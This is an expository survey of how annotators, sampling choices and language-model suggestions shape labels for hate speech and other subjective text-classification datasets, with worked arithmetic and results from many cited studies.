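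One tweet appeared to deny killing somebody's friend. The experts recognised it as a line from a song by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk, so labelling it as aggression would have been a mistake. Another tweet seemed to be about smoking marijuana, but the author had called the drug by the name of a rival he had allegedly killed, which is a way of insulting the rival's gang. Local knowledge made the first tweet less threatening than it looked and the second more threatening, so adjusting the threshold could not have corrected both.

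The two men's knowledge was hard to extract. They did not think of it as expertise, and at first they left out things they assumed everyone knew. They became more explicit after annotating tweets alongside people who were unfamiliar with gang life. Conflicts between gangs also kept changing, so the researchers had to keep consulting the two men.

In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) measured how much such knowledge changes the labels. Two Black Chicagoans, a community member and an outreach worker, labelled 1,851 tweets with images. So did two social-work students, whose training included a week of observing Twitter accounts and 100 practice posts. The researchers gave the Chicagoans no definitions because they wanted to learn from them what counted as aggression.

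| Annotator | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Community expert 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Community expert 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

The groups differed mainly over aggression. In about 95% of their disagreements about it, the experts had chosen the label and the students had not. Many of these tweets showed a hand gesture. The experts could tell "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows allegiance, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. A gesture made neither student significantly more likely to choose "aggression", so hiring more students like them would probably not have revealed that gestures mattered.

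Knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts had more reason to be cautious, since a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew, while the students may have held back for fear of reinforcing a stereotype. Two people can understand a tweet in the same way and still apply different thresholds when labelling it. The study had only two people in each group and no independent record of what the people tweeting meant, so it can't separate these explanations.

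Expertise in one subject may not carry over to another. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Waseem found that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about hate speech. Yet the classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on activists' labels still had a dialect gap, perhaps because people who know a lot about sexism don't necessarily understand African American English well.

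### Where experts disagree

The two community experts in Chicago often disagreed with each other. Their aggression labels had a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.23 for the students' aggression labels and 0.73 for the experts' substance use labels. Professionals with formal qualifications also disagree with each other, and their disagreements tend to be concentrated in particular areas.

For *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters*, two clinicians graded complications after liver surgery, with an overall kappa of 0.75. They agreed perfectly on patients with no complications and almost perfectly on patients who died, but kappa was only 0.41 and 0.48 for the two grades of life-threatening complication. Those two figures are imprecise because each grade had eight cases or fewer. Two psychiatrists who labelled clinical notes for *Ask Before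 You Diagnose* (2026) disagreed mostly about whether a note contained enough information for a diagnosis. When at least one of them diagnosed moderate recurrent depression, both did in 92.4% of cases, compared with 62.8% for unspecified dementia.

Experts on stigma also had trouble deciding what counted as stigma. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), two psychology professors and two doctoral students disagreed mainly over whether a text expressed stigma and how it did so. When all four agreed that stigma was present, they also largely agreed on which area of life it concerned. The experts' labels therefore give a classifier the least guidance on whether stigma is present, which it has to decide for every text.

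Lawyers can refer to written law, but they still have to interpret it. For *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), a doctoral candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a graduate in European law judged whether tweets were prosecutable as hate speech. The closest pair reached an agreement score of 0.59 for Italian law and 0.61 for UK law. In one case, two of the experts felt that a call for deportation did not necessarily show a racial motive. The researchers kept this uncertainty in the labels by marking a tweet "prosecutable" if all three experts thought it was, "likely prosecutable" if two did, and "unlikely" if only one did.

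*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), a study of French court decisions, compares such cases to what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called "open texture". A legal concept has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of cases that the rule does not clearly settle. Further legal training helps with the core, but competent lawyers can still disagree about the penumbra. Other disagreements come from the text. The practising lawyers in *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question* (2024) often disagreed about which area of law a layperson's problem belonged to, partly because the descriptions were legally imprecise.

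Balancing experts by age or gender is unlikely to capture these differences. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes experts' disagreement on the safety of mental-health chatbots as "framework-based and normative rather than demographic". Experts can disagree because they work within different professional frameworks, so a team that wants a range of expert opinion should recruit from more than one framework.

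### How training can give experts a shared slant

Sometimes an "expert" is someone the research team has trained. In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) had eight master's students label 1,700 sentences from American news articles as biased or not. Most of the students came from outside media studies, but all had at least six months' experience of working on media bias. In their first three weeks on the project, they met weekly to discuss their labels. The researchers refined the guidelines as the work went on and kept only labels that the annotators could justify, which led them to discard one annotator's work.

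Trained students labelled sentences for bias after crowdworkers had labelled the same ones. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.39 among the students and 0.21 among the crowdworkers. By majority vote, the students labelled 43.9% of the sentences biased and the crowdworkers 59.9%. Spinde and colleagues conclude that the students' labels are of higher quality and capture media bias better.

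The higher alpha shows consistency rather than accuracy, and the weekly meetings alone could have raised it. Suppose 20 of every 100 sentences are borderline, and annotators working separately call each of them biased half the time. If the annotators then agree at a meeting that such sentences are not biased, they stop disagreeing about them and the share of "biased" labels falls by 10 percentage points. Agreement rises and the share falls, as they did here, even if the group's decision was wrong. Removing people who can't justify their labels to the group may have a similar effect if the group finds some kinds of reasoning more persuasive than others.

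The researchers trained the students to take a politically neutral viewpoint but acknowledge in a footnote that they cannot guarantee full neutrality. One could look for a shared slant by training two groups separately, under different leaders but with the same initial guidelines, and comparing their labels. If each group agreed internally but not with the other, the meetings would have created part of the agreement. A second group would double the cost of the students' labelling, which was already about €10,000.

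Training doesn't always make annotators agree. For *Semantic Similarity Search Approach to Extract Exemplars of Stigmatizing and Positive Language*, four researchers with backgrounds in nursing or qualitative research labelled stigmatising language in maternity records. They had studied the same codebook and discussed examples, but their initial kappa was only 0.4.

### One expert labelling alone

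Experts are expensive, so many projects have only one annotator for most of their texts. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) notes that many studies of legal texts either use a single annotator or don't report agreement. Nobody can then distinguish the expert's personal habits from the category. If the Chicago project had hired only its first community expert, its dataset would have contained about 248 aggressive tweets. With only the second, it would have contained about 375, roughly 50% more, and neither dataset would have shown any sign of disagreement.

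*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* describes a project in Japanese primary care. Most notes were labelled by only one physician, but three physicians first labelled the same 216. They disagreed about what to record as fever when nobody had taken the patient's temperature, and their kappa for fever was about 0.02. They then settled on a single definition. Without the shared notes, the disagreement might have gone unnoticed, and the meaning of "fever" would have depended on which physician read the note.

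Measured agreement on the texts that annotators share also depends on what a team counts as disagreement. In *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries*, doctors were scarce and a single clinician annotated each report, apart from ten that two clinicians annotated independently. Their answers matched on 92.1% of the 443 questions that both answered. For another 139 questions, only one clinician thought the question relevant enough to answer. If those count as disagreements, agreement falls to about 70%.

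Ten reports is a small sample. If two experts agree on 80 of 100 randomly chosen texts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. If no second expert can label even 100 texts, the first can at least relabel some texts a few weeks later, which would expose slips but not a consistent bias.

A dataset with several annotators can also end up following one person's judgement, because someone has to settle their disagreements. Prabhakaran and colleagues observe that the "expert" who does this is often one of the study's authors. For *ANNOTARES* (2026), a dataset of German laws, the lead author labelled every text, five other people each labelled a part, and the lead author then resolved the disagreements. The final label followed the lead author in 12.7% of instances and the other annotator in 2.9%. The lead author may have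 been right more often because they understood the task better, but favouring their own first answers would produce the same figures. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* instead had a senior legal expert choose between labels that two other people had proposed. This is a better arrangement because an expert with no earlier answer to defend is less likely to be biased, particularly if the team hides who proposed which label.

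### Reweighting a lopsided pool

A team that wants a population's views may find that it has too few labels from one group and no money to collect more. Survey researchers often face the same problem, and they give more weight to the people they have too few of. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply this to annotation. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication, and it works by copying labels. Each label from group *s* gets the weight

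*w_s* = *P_s* / *S_s*

where *P_s* is the group's share of the population and *S_s* is its share of the annotator pool. The team multiplies all the weights by a convenient constant, rounds them to whole numbers, and includes each label that many times in the training data.

Suppose half the population is type A and half is type B, and type B people are more likely to find a tweet offensive. Each tweet has six labels from type A and three from type B. The weights are 0.5 ÷ (2/3) = 0.75 for type A and 0.5 ÷ (1/3) = 1.5 for type B. Multiplying by 4/3 turns these into 1 and 2, so the team includes each type A label once and each type B label twice. Each tweet then has six labels of each type.

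Eckman and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' experiment on screen layouts. For each tweet, they took the share *p* of the original annotators who had called it offensive. They then generated type A labels, which were "offensive" with probability *p* − β, and type B labels, which were "offensive" with probability *p* + β, varying β from 0.05 to 0.30. They trained the language model RoBERTa on a balanced pool with six labels of each type, on two skewed pools (six to three and nine to three), and on the six-to-three pool after applying PAIR.

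The skewed pools made the model's scores less accurate as estimates of the share of people who would object, and the error grew with β. PAIR reduced the error to about the level of the balanced pool. F1, which depends only on the model's yes-or-no decisions, hardly differed between the pools.

Some arithmetic helps to explain why. As long as no probability reaches 0 or 1, the average label in the six-to-three pool is

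[6(*p* − β) + 3(*p* + β)] / 9 = *p* − β/3

With β at 0.15, every score should be about 0.05 too low. At a threshold of 0.5, this changes the decision only for tweets whose true share is between 0.50 and 0.55, and most tweets fall outside that range. A team that reports only F1 could therefore miss a skewed annotator pool. The error would matter if someone read the scores as shares of the public or moved the threshold to where many tweets lie.

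PAIR did not improve the hate speech scores on the full set of test tweets, and for some values of β the skewed pools gave more accurate scores than the balanced one. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech and to the design of the simulation. If nobody had originally called a tweet hateful, type A annotators could not become less likely to call it hateful, but type B annotators became more likely to. The balanced pool's average therefore rose above the original share, which the paper's formula uses as the correct answer. On tweets that had divided the original annotators fairly evenly, where this problem doesn't arise, PAIR improved the scores for both categories.

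In the simulation, annotator type accounted for all of the difference in labelling, and the researchers knew each annotator's type. Real teams have to choose characteristics for which they have population figures, usually demographic ones, and rely on annotators to report them truthfully. Weighting reduces bias only to the extent that those characteristics are related to the labels. In Sap and colleagues' first study, race accounted for about 1% of the variation in how offensive people found anti-Black posts, while racist beliefs accounted for about 26%, so weighting by race would have done little to correct labels from a pool whose beliefs differed from the population's.

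Copying labels also adds no information. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of equally weighted labels that would be as precise as a weighted set:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 12² / (6 × 1² + 3 × 2²) = 8

So the 12 labels in the example are worth 8, fewer than the 9 the team collected. If the pool had eleven type A labels and one type B label, the team would have to include the type B label 11 times. The resulting 22 labels would be worth fewer than 4, and any mistake by the type B annotator would count as the opinion of half the population.

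When a group has no annotators, *S_s* is zero and the weight is undefined. PAIR can't supply the views of people who never labelled anything, so the team has to recruit them.

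## Choosing which texts get labelled

Offensive texts are hard to find. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At that rate, a team that wanted 1,000 abusive examples from a random sample would have to label between about 33,000 and a million tweets. Most teams therefore look for a way to pick texts that requires less labelling, which changes the mix of texts the classifier learns from.

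### Random samples, keywords and pooled predictions

In a random sample, every text has the same chance of selection, so the labelled set resembles the site's posts as a whole. But it may include almost no offensive posts from a small group. If 5% of posts are in one dialect and a tenth of those are offensive, a random sample of 1,000 posts will include about five offensive ones in that dialect.

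Many teams instead search for posts that contain words from a list of slurs and insults. This finds abuse with little effort, but it misses abusive posts that use none of the words. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) used an alternative called pooling, which comes from search engine evaluation. They trained five kinds of model on each of five existing hate speech datasets and ran the models over a large random sample of tweets. Any tweet that at least one model scored above a threshold went into a pool, and annotators labelled a random selection from it. Labelling only the highest-scoring tweets had produced less varied examples.

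About 14% of the selected tweets were hateful. For every 100 hateful tweets with a word from a standard list, the dataset had 14.6 hateful tweets without one. An earlier dataset that combined keywords with random sampling had 10.4, and a dataset built only from the list would have none. But most of the pooling models were trained on keyword-based datasets, so the pool may still miss kinds of abuse that those datasets lack.

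A BERT-based classifier trained on part of the new dataset found 65 of the 119 hateful test tweets that contained a listed word and 4 of the 15 that didn't. Fifteen tweets are too few for a precise comparison, but a keyword-based test set would have left them out.

### When the classifier learns the topic

Wiegand and colleagues trained the same simple classifier on six abuse datasets. One contained 16,165 tweets that its creators had found with 17 search terms. On this dataset, the classifier's F1, averaged over abusive and harmless tweets, was 80.5. This score was surprisingly high because only 44% of the abusive tweets contained an openly abusive word, and the classifier scored about 70 to 72 on the two other datasets built around chosen topics or search terms.

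The words most strongly associated with the "abusive" label included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". Many tweets in the dataset were about whether women should be football commentators, and most of those were sexist. The researchers then ran the classifier on 500 random tweets that mentioned "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were.

A few authors also dominated the dataset. One account had written 99% of the racist tweets, and two had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising those people's favourite subjects and phrases.

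Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words that had nothing to do with abuse, and F1 fell to 74.7. Other misleading words remained, so this drop probably understates the problem. The classifier trained on these tweets scored between 53 and 62 on the other five datasets. By contrast, the two largest datasets had started from random samples of Wikipedia comments and tweets, and classifiers trained on either one scored about 85 on the other.

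The classifier would have made these mistakes even if annotators had labelled every football tweet correctly, because its training data contained so few harmless tweets about football. Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random tweets that contain the misleading words and limiting how many texts come from each author.

Comparing datasets from different websites mixes the effect of sampling with differences between the sites. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated the two by drawing sets of 20,000 comments from one collection at a time. With comments chosen at random, F1 for the abusive category was 65.6 on Wikipedia and 33.7 on Civil Comments. With comments chosen for topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism", it fell to 52.0 and 28.9. Topic sampling made abuse harder to detect on both sites, but its effect was smaller than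 the difference between the sites. Each classifier was tested on comments chosen in the same way as its training comments, so the experiment can't show which one would work best on a site's ordinary comments.

### Uncertainty sampling

In active learning, the current model chooses which texts people label next. The most common version is uncertainty sampling, which Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested in this form:

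1. Annotators label a small random set, 2.5% of the available texts in these experiments.
2. The team trains a model on those labels.
3. The model gives every unlabelled text a score *s*, and a program calculates the uncertainty of each score.
4. Annotators label the texts with the highest uncertainty.
5. The team adds the new labels, retrains the model and returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

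The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

entropy = −[*s* log *s* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *s*)]

A score of 0.97 has an entropy of 0.13, a score of 0.20 has 0.50, and a score of 0.55 has 0.69, close to the maximum. With two categories, the method picks the texts whose scores are nearest to 0.5.

A score near 0.5 can mean that the model has seen too few similar texts, in which case more labels will help. But a well-trained model predicts the share of annotators who would apply the label, so it should also give 0.5 to a text that divides them evenly. Entropy can't distinguish the two cases. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that uncertainty sampling is therefore unsuitable when annotators genuinely disagree. They describe an alternative by Baumler and colleagues, which trains a model to predict how much annotators will disagree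 about each text, then picks the texts for which the classifier's uncertainty differs most from that prediction.

Uncertainty sampling also makes the choice of annotators matter more. Suppose a site has 1,000 unlabelled comments. On 100 of them, 80% of group A and 20% of group B would object, and on the other 900, 5% of each group would. Suppose also that the first labels came equally from both groups, so the model scores the disputed comments at about 0.5. The team can now afford 100 more labels and takes them all from one group:

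| How the team picks 100 comments | Disputed comments among them | "Offensive" labels from group A | "Offensive" labels from group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| By uncertainty | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The choice of group changes the expected number of "offensive" labels by 6 in the random sample and by 60 in the uncertain sample. Given enough labels, an ideal classifier would learn the same scores from either sample. But a real classifier applies what it learns from one kind of comment to others with similar wording, so a training set full of disputed comments may cause one group's view to affect the scores of more comments.

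To find rare abuse, a team can instead label the posts that the model rates most likely to be abusive. Rahman and colleagues simulated both rules on their pooled tweets, and this rule consistently did better than uncertainty sampling. After annotators had labelled half the set, active learning had found about 80% of the hateful tweets, compared with the 50% expected from random selection. The combined human and model labels reached an F1 of at least 0.9, but that figure overstates the model's accuracy because half of the labels were human.

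### Texts chosen for one model and reused for another

Labelled datasets often stay in use after the model that helped to select their texts has been replaced. Lowell and colleagues tested how well such datasets train other kinds of model, using three kinds of classifier and four datasets of reviews, questions and other sentences. Active learning, in which a model selects the texts to be labelled, beat random sampling in 60.9% of cases when the same kind of model was then trained on those texts, but in only 37.5% when a different kind was.

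Some of the losses were large. On customer reviews, one neural network was right 74.1% of the time after training on a random fifth of the available texts, but only 65.2% of the time after training on the same number of texts chosen by a committee of models of another kind. At least one selection method beat random sampling for three-quarters of the combinations of model, dataset and training set size, but a team starting a project can't know which method will do so.

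In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained four pretrained language models to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. Each classifier was trained on 30 labelled comments at first, with 50 more added in each of ten rounds. None of the four active-learning methods tested for choosing these comments reliably beat random sampling. Selection by entropy came closest to doing so, with an average F1 over the rounds of 0.658 using human labels, compared with 0.647 for random sampling.

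Active learning could help less here because a language model had already removed comments that weren't about immigration. Hakimi and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to unfiltered comments, where finding relevant texts is part of the task. Their human training labels also came from one annotator per comment. On the most contested topics, two annotators agreed only 56% to 69% of the time, so another annotator would probably have reversed some of the labels on comments that the model selected as uncertain.

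### Weighting the texts back

A team that knows how its sample differs from the site's traffic can correct for the difference with importance weights. These follow the same formula as PAIR's weights, but for groups of texts instead of annotators: a group's share of traffic divided by its share of the labelled set. Suppose a keyword search has filled 30% of a labelled set with posts in one dialect, which makes up only 5% of traffic:

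| | Share of traffic | Share of labelled set | Weight | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect posts | 5% | 30% | 0.17 | 58% |
| Other posts | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 10% |

Without weights, the share of "offensive" labels is 0.30 × 0.58 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 24.4%. With weights, it is 0.05 × 0.58 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 12.4%, the share we would expect from the same annotators on a random sample.

Weighting doesn't change the share of dialect posts labelled offensive, which stays at 58%, because it reduces the influence of every dialect post equally, whatever its label. Suppose that only 20% of the dialect posts are offensive by the team's reference standard, and that the labels on other posts are right. The correct overall rate is then 10.5%, and the weighted figure is 1.9 percentage points too high. Without weights, the labelled set would show 24.4% instead of its correct rate of 13%, an error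 of 11.4 points. Weighting makes the overall error look much smaller, but annotators still label dialect posts offensive 38 points too often.

A team can also use the weights in training, by multiplying the penalty for each text by its weight. For posts that the classifier can tell apart only by their dialect, the ideal score stays at 0.58. The weights matter more for wording that doesn't reveal the dialect. If a phrase gave the model no clue about a post's group, its ideal score would fall from 0.244 to 0.124.

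When texts have different chances of selection, each text's weight is one divided by its chance. A post with a 1 in 200 chance stands for 200 posts. But uncertainty sampling that always takes the most uncertain texts gives the rest no chance of selection, so weighting cannot make the sample represent them. The team therefore has to reserve part of its budget for random selection and record each text's chance of selection. As with PAIR, weighting also reduces precision. In the dialect example, 1,000 weighted labels give about as much precision as 770 equally weighted ones.

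### Choosing the annotator as well as the text

Importance weights and PAIR both make corrections after labelling. A team can also choose who labels each text during labelling. For the disputed comments in the earlier example, one label from each group would give an expected average of 0.5, whereas two from group A would give 0.8.

*ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) gives a model a separate output for each annotator, so the system can choose both a text and who labels it. On two datasets, the method performed about as well as training on all the individual labels, while saving 70% of the annotation budget.

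*Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that picks a text and then an annotator to label it, aiming to cover a wide range of views. Gruber and colleagues describe this as a way to balance annotators' perspectives so that the labels better reflect the range of interpretations in the population. Van der Meer and colleagues tested several ways of choosing annotators on seven tasks, drawn from datasets about chatbot safety, hate speech and moral values. The method used labels more efficiently and did well on measures that count minority and majority views equally. It needed a large and varied pool of annotators, because choosing among a few similar annotators makes little difference.

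Collecting extra labels from one group can make results worse for others. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) used a language model to rate texts and a small number of human ratings to correct its estimates of each group's average opinion. After a first round of randomly selected human ratings, a program used annotators' demographics to predict which groups the model would be most wrong about, and requested more ratings from those groups. It then weighted the ratings to correct for their unequal chances of selection. The table shows the average error in estimates of how offensive each age group found Reddit comments, using GPT-5.2 and 200 human ratings per trial.

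| Age group | Ratings collected at random | Ratings targeted at predicted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 2.4 points | 7.3 points |
| 35–49 | 3.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 50 and over | 5.6 points | 5.2 points |

Targeting raised the number of ratings from people aged 50 and over from about 22 to 26. The error for this group fell slightly, but the error for the youngest group tripled, even though that group supplied almost as many ratings as before. Uneven weights may be the cause, because they make estimates less stable. On a politeness task, targeting helped the oldest group more, reducing its error from 13.6 to 11.2 points, but the average error across age groups still rose. Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to help the groups that a model represents worst, and don't claim it improves the average.

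The method also shares a weakness with uncertainty sampling. Its predictions of error don't show whether the language model misunderstands a group or the group's members disagree strongly among themselves, so money may go to ratings that can't reduce the disagreement.

How many labels a team needs from each person is less clear. *Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation* (2024) describes a system that first learns from a few annotators, then asks each new annotator to label a few carefully chosen texts. With as little as 25% of the original annotation budget, it captured individual views better than earlier methods, and its performance varied less between annotators. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues examined a larger collection of datasets and several kinds of model that predict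 individual annotators' ratings. The models did better on people who tended to agree with others, but not significantly better on people who had supplied more labels. The study compared existing annotators and did not collect extra labels from the same people, so more labels might still help with someone whose views are unusual.

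## Letting a language model suggest or supply the labels

A team that can't afford enough human labels may use a language model in one of two ways. In pre-annotation, the model suggests a label for each text and a person reviews it. Alternatively, the model labels the texts and people check a sample at most. In that case, the team can find the model's errors by comparing its labels with independent human ones. Pre-annotation makes that comparison harder because the reviewers have already seen the model's labels.

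### How suggestions change people's labels

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how strongly suggestions affect annotators. Their 410 crowdworkers made over 7,000 annotations of excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. The main experiment used 200 excerpts about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a list of 20 themes such as family influence or mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted as present if at least three chose it.

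One group worked without help. Three other groups saw the themes that GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, had picked for the excerpt:

- as a list headed "Suggested tags"
- as the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- as highlighted options on the answer screen

The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
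|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not stop the suggestions from influencing them, since all three formats had a similar effect on the majority's labels. Highlighting produced the most unanimous answers.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. Its average F1 was 0.47 when the researchers scored its labels against the majority of unassisted annotators, and 0.79 when they scored the same labels against annotators who had seen them. The score for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The suggestions would also have changed the results of an analysis. Without them, "basing decisions on data" appeared in 4 excerpts and was the rarest of the personal reasons for getting vaccinated. With GPT-4's list on screen, it appeared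 in 19 and tied for second most common.

Annotators spent 66 to 79 seconds on an excerpt with suggestions and 54 seconds without them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident with suggestions. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the shift.

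None of this proves that the assisted labels were worse. The unassisted crowdworkers often disagreed with each other, and GPT-4 may have noticed themes they overlooked. The community workers who wrote the list of themes could have supplied a reference standard, but the experiment only compared crowdworkers who had GPT-4's help with those who didn't.

### Why agreement rises

Shared suggestions raise agreement even when they are worthless. Suppose annotators working alone would apply a label to any text 40% of the time, whatever it contains, so their kappa is 0. A program now flips a coin for each text and suggests the label if the coin lands heads. Annotators adopt the program's answer half the time and otherwise judge as before. The chance that an annotator applies the label is then

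heads: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

tails: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

Two annotators now agree on 63% of texts, compared with 50.5% expected by chance, and kappa rises to 0.25. If the team treats the majority label from five annotators as correct, the coin appears to be right on 89% of texts, up from 50%. Hiring more annotators would raise that figure, because the majority label from a larger group matches the coin more often.

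After pre-annotation, kappa may rise only because all the annotators saw the same suggestions, although teams normally read a rise as a sign of clearer guidelines or more careful work.

### Reviewing suggestions that have a right answer

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task in which they could check every answer. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves. Each person saw ten tables and was scored on the last seven, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

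Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. As in the same team's earlier work on labelling screens, they avoided the answer that took more effort. They missed more errors than the other participants but rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68%, compared with 66%). The difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and time on the task.

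A small change in accuracy can come with a larger change in the kind of error that remains. Suppose a model labels 1,000 comments and gets 900 right. Strict reviewers catch 70% of its mistakes but wrongly reject 10% of its correct labels, which leaves 30 + 90 = 120 errors, more than the model's original 100. Lenient reviewers catch 50% of the mistakes and wrongly reject 3% of the correct labels, which leaves 50 + 27 = 77. The lenient reviewers' labels are more accurate, but 65% of the remaining errors are the model's own, compared with 25% for the strict reviewers. If the model makes most of its mistakes on one dialect, the leniently reviewed labels will carry more of that bias.

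Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey on the subject a week or more earlier, those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more correct suggestions but were more accurate overall. Starting the task with three right or three wrong suggestions made no meaningful difference. Neither did a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10%, though a larger bonus might have worked.

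Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the task's definitions. The 31% figure comes from very few tables, but it is worrying for text classification, where most mistakes are about whether a text fits a definition. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped or harmed people overall.

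### Do experts resist suggestions better?

Experts may anchor less because they can compare a suggestion with their own knowledge. But both experiments used crowdworkers, and Schroeder and colleagues leave the question to later research. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a system that helps experts judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results. The experts could see and change everything the model produced. Their changes could be counted, but the paper could not rule out that the model had influenced the answers they left alone. It cites a 2024 study by Choi and colleagues. According to Schroeder and colleagues, analysts in that study listed different topics in a set of texts depending on whether they had seen a model's list.

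Technical expertise could even make anchoring worse. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably view AI more favourably than most people do, and so may miss more errors when they review a system's output.

### Recording a judgement before showing the model's

The simplest protection is to show the model's label only after the annotator has recorded their own. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, does this when it labels sentences by who could plausibly say them, such as a parent or a vegetarian. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company revised a set of older labels. The original annotators were usually right when they applied a label, but for most labels they had found only about half of the sentences that needed it. A model found some of the sentences they had missed, including an Italian one meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

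Duolingo had one annotator per language relabel sentences without seeing the model's answers, and a senior expert reviewed some of the cases where the two differed. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. This rule is useful because, with yes-or-no labels, any label changed in such a review changes to the model's answer. If an annotator and a model agree on 80 of 100 texts and an expert sides with the model on half of the other 20, agreement rises to 90%, but any mistakes the annotator and model share in the first 80 stay hidden. Duolingo's expert also checked randomly chosen labels, which can reveal shared mistakes.

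Labelling a text before seeing the model's suggestion takes more work than approving the suggestion. A team that decides to show suggestions should set aside a random sample of texts for people to label without them. The sample need not be huge. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, 200 excerpts were enough to show the theme's rise from 4 to 19, a difference of more than three standard errors.

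The unassisted sample also makes a log of changes easier to interpret. If reviewers change only 8% of suggestions, the model may be very accurate or the reviewers may be deferring to its suggestions. If people who haven't seen the suggestions disagree with 25% of them, the reviewers are probably deferring. The log should therefore record the suggestion, the reviewer's answer and whether the reviewer answered before seeing the suggestion. Beck and colleagues also recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group rejects, so that nobody saves effort by approving a label. They propose planting known errors throughout a task to see whether reviewers notice them.

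### Whose judgements does a model reproduce?

When a model labels alone, it receives the guidelines as a prompt, and its interpretation of them replaces the annotators'. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared 13 models, up to GPT-5.5, with three PhD students in political science on 14 classification tasks. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.61 among them and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between them and every model except the oldest. On the other seven tasks, alpha was 0.28 among the students and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between them and the same models. The 165 crowdworkers agreed with the students less than these models did.

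The models also had trouble with the same texts as the students. When two students agreed on a text in the first set of tasks, the models matched the third student about 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the two disagreed. A clearer codebook for one task raised agreement among the students (alpha) from about 0.27 to 0.64 and improved the results of most of the recent models, though two small ones got worse. The students had no training or practice on the tasks, so a well-trained team would have been harder to match.

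People and models can find the same texts difficult but tend towards different labels for them. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 mini matched 86.4% of 7,838 human labels for hate speech. It labelled as hate 748 texts that people had not, but left out only 299 that people had. The model would therefore overstate the share of hate speech by about 5.7 percentage points relative to the human labels.

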